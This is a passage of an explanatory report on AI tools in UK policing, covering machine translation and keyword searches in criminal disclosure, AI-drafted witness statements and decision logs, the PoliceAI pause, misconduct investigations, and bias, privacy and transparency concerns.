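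TOEX's most striking courtroom example may not have involved machine translation. As noted earlier, a South Wales detective thanked TOEX for a quick translation after a late defence statement had delayed two young victims' pre-recorded cross-examination. In the comment, published by the TOEX Programme, the detective mentioned neither Translate nor a linguist, and didn't say which document was translated. It could have been the defence statement or, for example, messages that the statement made relevant. A machine translation may be good enough to tell a prosecutor what a document is about, but a linguist should check any wording that a barrister plans to put to a child.

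Witness statements need particular care because they are supposed to be the witness's own account. In *R v Jerome Gibson*, decided on 22 September 2026, the Court of Appeal considered a statement that a police officer had produced with Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant. The officer had given it a victim's interview transcript and asked for the most "impactful" statement possible, to secure the highest sentence. The court called this "deplorable" and said that nobody should ever rely on a statement prepared this way in a criminal case (Dolan and Hill, 2026, *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*).

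The offender, sentenced to 44 months, lost his appeal on this point because the judge had recognised the rhetoric and relied only on facts the victim gave in interview. Dolan and Hill, who are barristers, argue that the problem was the officer's corruption of the evidence, not the technology. They point out that police officers may write a statement for a witness. The statement must accurately reflect the witness's account of the facts, without argument, and the witness must read it or hear it read, then sign it as true. A good transcript could help an officer do this, since it preserves what the witness said.

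### What the defence must see

Prosecutors also have duties concerning messages they don't intend to use. Under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, they must disclose anything that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining their case or helping the defence. The Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026) explains how this works:

1. Investigators follow all reasonable lines of inquiry, including those that point away from the suspect, and keep the relevant material.
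2. A disclosure officer examines that material and lists whatever the prosecution does not plan to use. The defence normally sees this list, while sensitive items go on a separate one.
3. The disclosure officer draws the prosecutor's attention to items that may meet the legal test.
4. The prosecutor decides what to disclose, and keeps reviewing that decision as the case develops.

The Attorney General's Guidelines explain how to apply these duties when there is too much digital material to read. Under the Guidelines, officers may use keyword searches and sampling, and should record what they did. They should also take a "thinking" approach, choosing searches that fit the issues in the case.

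That is hard to reconcile with using one search for everything. Suppose the girl wrote to a friend that one of the men wasn't at the flat on the night in question. A search for "hotel", "girls" and "money" would miss the message, even with a perfect translation. A mistranslation could also reverse its meaning. In Romanian, "he wasn't there" is "n-a fost acolo", but people often leave out the hyphen, and software that misread "na fost" could produce "he was there". A message that helps the defence would then appear to help the prosecution.

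DART's built-in keyword lists have a similar limitation because TOEX grouped them by type of crime. The lists should be good at finding signs of offending, but a disclosure officer also needs to look for alibis, denials and friendly messages sent after an alleged assault. The officer would have to choose search terms for these after learning what the defence disputes.

The legal duty remains with people if the software misses something. The man's lawyers can ask for more searches. They can also ask the judge to order disclosure under section 8 of the 1996 Act, if they have served a defence statement and have reasonable cause to believe that the prosecution holds something it should have disclosed. He could have told them about a message on his own phone, but a message between two girls is much harder to request because he and his lawyers may not know it exists.

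If someone finds the message during the trial, the judge may adjourn, or the prosecution may have to reconsider its case. If it emerges only after a conviction, the man can appeal, and the Court of Appeal must quash the conviction if it thinks the verdict is unsafe. One missed message doesn't always make a conviction unsafe, since other evidence may place him at the flat. But it could mean that a jury convicted an innocent man, even if officers searched sensibly and broke no rules.

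Keeping the original data is therefore essential. The police should also keep their search terms and the English translation they searched, because Microsoft may change its models and the same Romanian text could then produce different English. TOEX's platform deletes the data after processing, so the force has to keep these records itself.

### The planned disclosure reforms

In July 2026 the government agreed to amend the code of practice under the 1996 Act. The change would make clear that officers and prosecutors may use technology to find relevant and disclosable material, and that nobody has to review every item by hand. The government described technology as an aid to professional judgement and promised a shared protocol on AI for investigators, prosecutors and the defence. Police chiefs and the Crown Prosecution Service already have a joint procedure for using AI in investigations.

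The workload explains the change. According to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, police officers spent about 532,000 hours in 2022/23 on disclosure and case files for cases that prosecutors then decided not to pursue. PoliceAI is due to pilot the summarising tools, and the department hopes to extend them to all forces in 2027.

Lawyers at Peters & Peters welcomed the plan to include the defence in the forum that will discuss these tools, but were uneasy about the rest. In *Paint by Numbers, Disclosure by Algorithm* (2026), they ask what a defence team can request, and from whom, if it suspects the prosecution's AI has missed something. The independent review behind the reforms had recommended that an officer certify in each Crown Court case that any advanced technology was correctly set up and competently used. The government preferred to rely on each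 organisation's general assurance processes. It accepted only in principle that the defence should be able to propose search terms and see the results.

The firm was discussing AI in disclosure generally, but its question is particularly hard for TOEX to answer. A general assurance about Translate would need evidence of how often it misses or reverses a meaning, and TOEX appears to have published none. A defence lawyer could be told that the police had used a tested and secure platform without knowing whether it could accurately translate a teenager's Romanian.

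### The pause on AI in case files

The police have paused some uses of AI in court documents, but the pause seems narrower than many headlines suggest. In early June 2026 Alex Murray, PoliceAI's interim director, told the Financial Times that he had instructed "some" forces to stop using AI to turn interview records into statements. *Brytyjski wymiar sprawiedliwości zmaga się z nowym problemem. Chodzi o AI*, an account of the interview in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, adds that he had similar concerns about the lists of material for the defence. When asked, he said he knew of no prosecutions that had collapsed because of AI.

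Murray was concerned that commercially available AI tends to invent convincing falsehoods. He still supported using AI in investigations, for example to search hours of street camera footage for a suspect or to find child abuse material on social networks, according to ABC Color's *Piden a la policía en Inglaterra y Gales que no use la* (2026). IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* reported that some forces had started using such tools before anyone had finished assessing them, and that Murray wanted to "slow it down a bit".

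Murray does not appear to have mentioned TOEX. Using Translate or DART to find leads is the kind of investigative work he said could continue. Transcribe is closer to what he wanted paused because it produces an interview record, but it doesn't turn that record into a statement. An officer who pasted the transcript into Copilot and asked for a statement would be doing what Murray wanted forces to stop. It is also uncertain whether the pause is legally binding, since chief constables, not PoliceAI, decide which tools their officers use.

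Two investigations at Derbyshire Constabulary became public after the pause and did not prompt it. The first is a criminal investigation. In mid-June the force said it was examining whether an officer had perverted the course of justice by using AI "to create evidential material in a number of cases". The officer was off frontline duties and the police had made no arrests, according to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026). Henrys reported in *Police officer being investigated ‘for using AI to create evidential material’* that the Crown Prosecution Service had contacted defence teams and courts that might be affected.

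The second investigation, which became public in October, concerns a different officer, a detective. Derbyshire referred the case to the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog, on 23 June. According to the IOPC (2026), the detective allegedly used AI to create policy decisions, assess risk and justify decisions, and entered sensitive case data. Derbyshire had allowed officers to use Copilot for drafting and summarising since May 2025, provided they did not enter operational, sensitive or personal data.

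HuffPost Greece's *Βρετανία*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the case involved decision logs. Detectives use these to record why they took each step, and defence lawyers may examine them. An AI-written log could contain a plausible reason that the detective never had, which would mislead a court even if every fact in the log was correct.

Neither case is known to involve TOEX software, but both show why a force needs clear instructions about which tools officers can use with case data. TOEX built its platform to process material from seized phones, while Derbyshire barred officers from putting such material into Copilot. A busy detective may see both as just Microsoft-based programs on a work computer.

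In October the IOPC warned police chiefs that officers could commit misconduct without realising it if their force's AI policy was unclear or out of date. It was running two investigations into alleged gross misconduct involving AI, and knew of others that forces were handling themselves. Its director general, Rachel Watson, also said misuse of AI could cause trials to collapse.

As of early December, PoliceAI does not appear to have announced an end to the pause. The government's plans for AI summaries may be consistent with the pause, because the Home Office has promised to test such tools under human oversight before wider use. The dispute may therefore be more about how much testing AI needs before it helps with case files than about whether it should help at all.

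### Objections and replies

Most published objections are to police AI in general, and the critics named here were not writing specifically about TOEX. Several of these objections still apply to its tools.

Privacy is the oldest concern. Liberty, a human rights organisation, wants binding rules on what data the police can feed into AI systems. Its *Demand Limits on Police AI* also calls for anyone affected by an AI-assisted decision to have the right to know about it and challenge it. Police plans, however, are moving towards more analysis. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) describes tools under development with the American company Palantir that would let investigators use AI to analyse mobile phone data, along with a huge increase in data sharing between forces.

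Cheap translation removes a practical limit on intrusion, though TOEX can reply that the platform doesn't keep the data officers upload and that the law already requires searches to be proportionate. The force that was quoted £2,000 for its Iraqi text had a good financial reason to translate only what it needed. At 83p, translating everything is easier than choosing, and the suspect's relatives and the victim's friends lose privacy as a result. Officers can reduce this harm by exporting only the relevant conversations before they use Translate.

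Peters & Peters warn that AI can inherit any historical skew in the police records used to train it. If officers in one area stopped and reported Asian men more often than white men who behaved in the same way, a model trained on those reports could learn that pattern. Missing ethnicity data makes such bias hard to detect, and Casey found that ethnicity was not recorded for about two-thirds of perpetrators in the data on group-based abuse. Suppose a tool produces 300 false alerts about men, and the police have recorded ethnicity for only 100 of them, 40 of whom are Asian. The true share of Asian men could be anywhere from 13% (if none of the other 200 are Asian) to 80% (if all of them are).

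Under the Equality Act 2010, police forces have a legal duty to check whether the software they use is biased by race or sex. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over live facial recognition, partly because the force had not done enough to check this. The duty also applies to other software, so a force using ICE or Scan Assist should ask TOEX for evidence about bias, though TOEX may need better records to produce it. Making ethnicity recording mandatory, as Casey recommended, would help with this testing as well as with crime statistics.

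Predictive analytics attracts the strongest criticism. Liberty says algorithms that predict who will commit crimes or become victims are discriminatory. The University of Queensland's *Will AI tools make better police officers* (2026) cites Qlik Sense, which Avon and Somerset Police use to monitor how likely someone is to offend or reoffend. It argues that such tools have often flagged the wrong people, and that officers can lose their own ability to connect pieces of information.

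TOEX responds that people assess anything the models on its Data Platform flag. But it has not said whether those models look for possible victims or possible offenders, so the objection is hard to judge.

The value of human review depends on how people behave once software has given an answer. Thorne (2026), in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*, argues that oversight requires someone to be responsible for establishing that the information is accurate and traceable, and that having a person somewhere in the process is not enough. The psychologists May and Milne, in *Investigative interviews are key to solving crimes*, do not oppose AI in principle, but think it is entering investigations quickly and without acceptable scientific standards.

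A case the software misses can be more dangerous than a false alert, because nothing prompts anyone to review it. TOEX sensibly designed ICE as a second check, run after staff have read the reports. But if staff expect the software to catch whatever they miss, they may read less carefully, and the two checks will be weaker than they look. Managers could test for this by occasionally inserting known exploitation reports and seeing whether staff flag them before ICE runs.

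### Which safeguards are public?

TOEX lists several safeguards for each tool, but its description does not include the documents that would let outsiders judge them.

| Safeguard | Purpose | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Information risk assurance report | Examines the tool's security risks | TOEX's statement that each tool has one |
| Data protection impact assessment | Sets out the risks to people's rights and how to reduce them | TOEX's statement that each tool has one |
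| Penetration test to the government-backed CHECK standard | Specialists try to break in | TOEX's statement that each tool has had one |
| Audit application | Captures information about each use | National totals for some tools |
| PoliceAI registry | Will describe each police AI tool, its risks and how forces reduce them | No published registry found by early December 2026 |
| Government algorithm register | Publishes descriptions of algorithmic tools in the public sector | TOEX does not mention an entry |

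TOEX has a good reason not to publish the penetration tests, which criminals could use to find weaknesses. It has less reason to keep the data protection assessments secret. The law does not require TOEX to publish them, but TOEX could release a version without the sensitive details. Readers could then check, for example, whether TOEX had considered the privacy of people who appear in somebody else's messages.

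The audit application could be useful in court as well as for evaluation. If it records who ran a tool, when, and with what settings, it could help a disclosure officer explain a search to the defence. TOEX says only that it captures "metrics around each use", which might mean no more than a character count.

The planned PoliceAI registry should eventually fill some of the gaps. The government wants it to describe what each tool does, why the police use it and how they checked its reliability. The Home Office says PoliceAI is developing the registry with CENTRIC, a research centre at Sheffield Hallam University. *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing*, a Police Professional article about an academic study of police AI, reported that the first version was due in the autumn. The study made 26 recommendations, including independent national evaluation of tools other than facial recognition.

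The registry may still be incomplete. *England and Wales*, by the civil liberties monitoring group Statewatch, notes that the government expects the registry to follow the exemptions in freedom of information law, so police could withhold details to protect investigations, national security or commercial interests. Statewatch also argues that entries will not be compulsory. The government has said it expects all chief constables to complete the registry and "will act" if they don't, but has not said how.

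The government's expectation is addressed to chief constables, but TOEX is a national programme, so it might also be unclear who should describe Translate. All 43 chief constables could describe it separately, or each could assume that TOEX will. A single entry from TOEX, with error rates by language and type of recording, would be more useful than 43 similar ones. PoliceAI could help produce it, since the government has asked the centre to pilot transcription and translation tools in its first year and to evaluate the accuracy of police AI.
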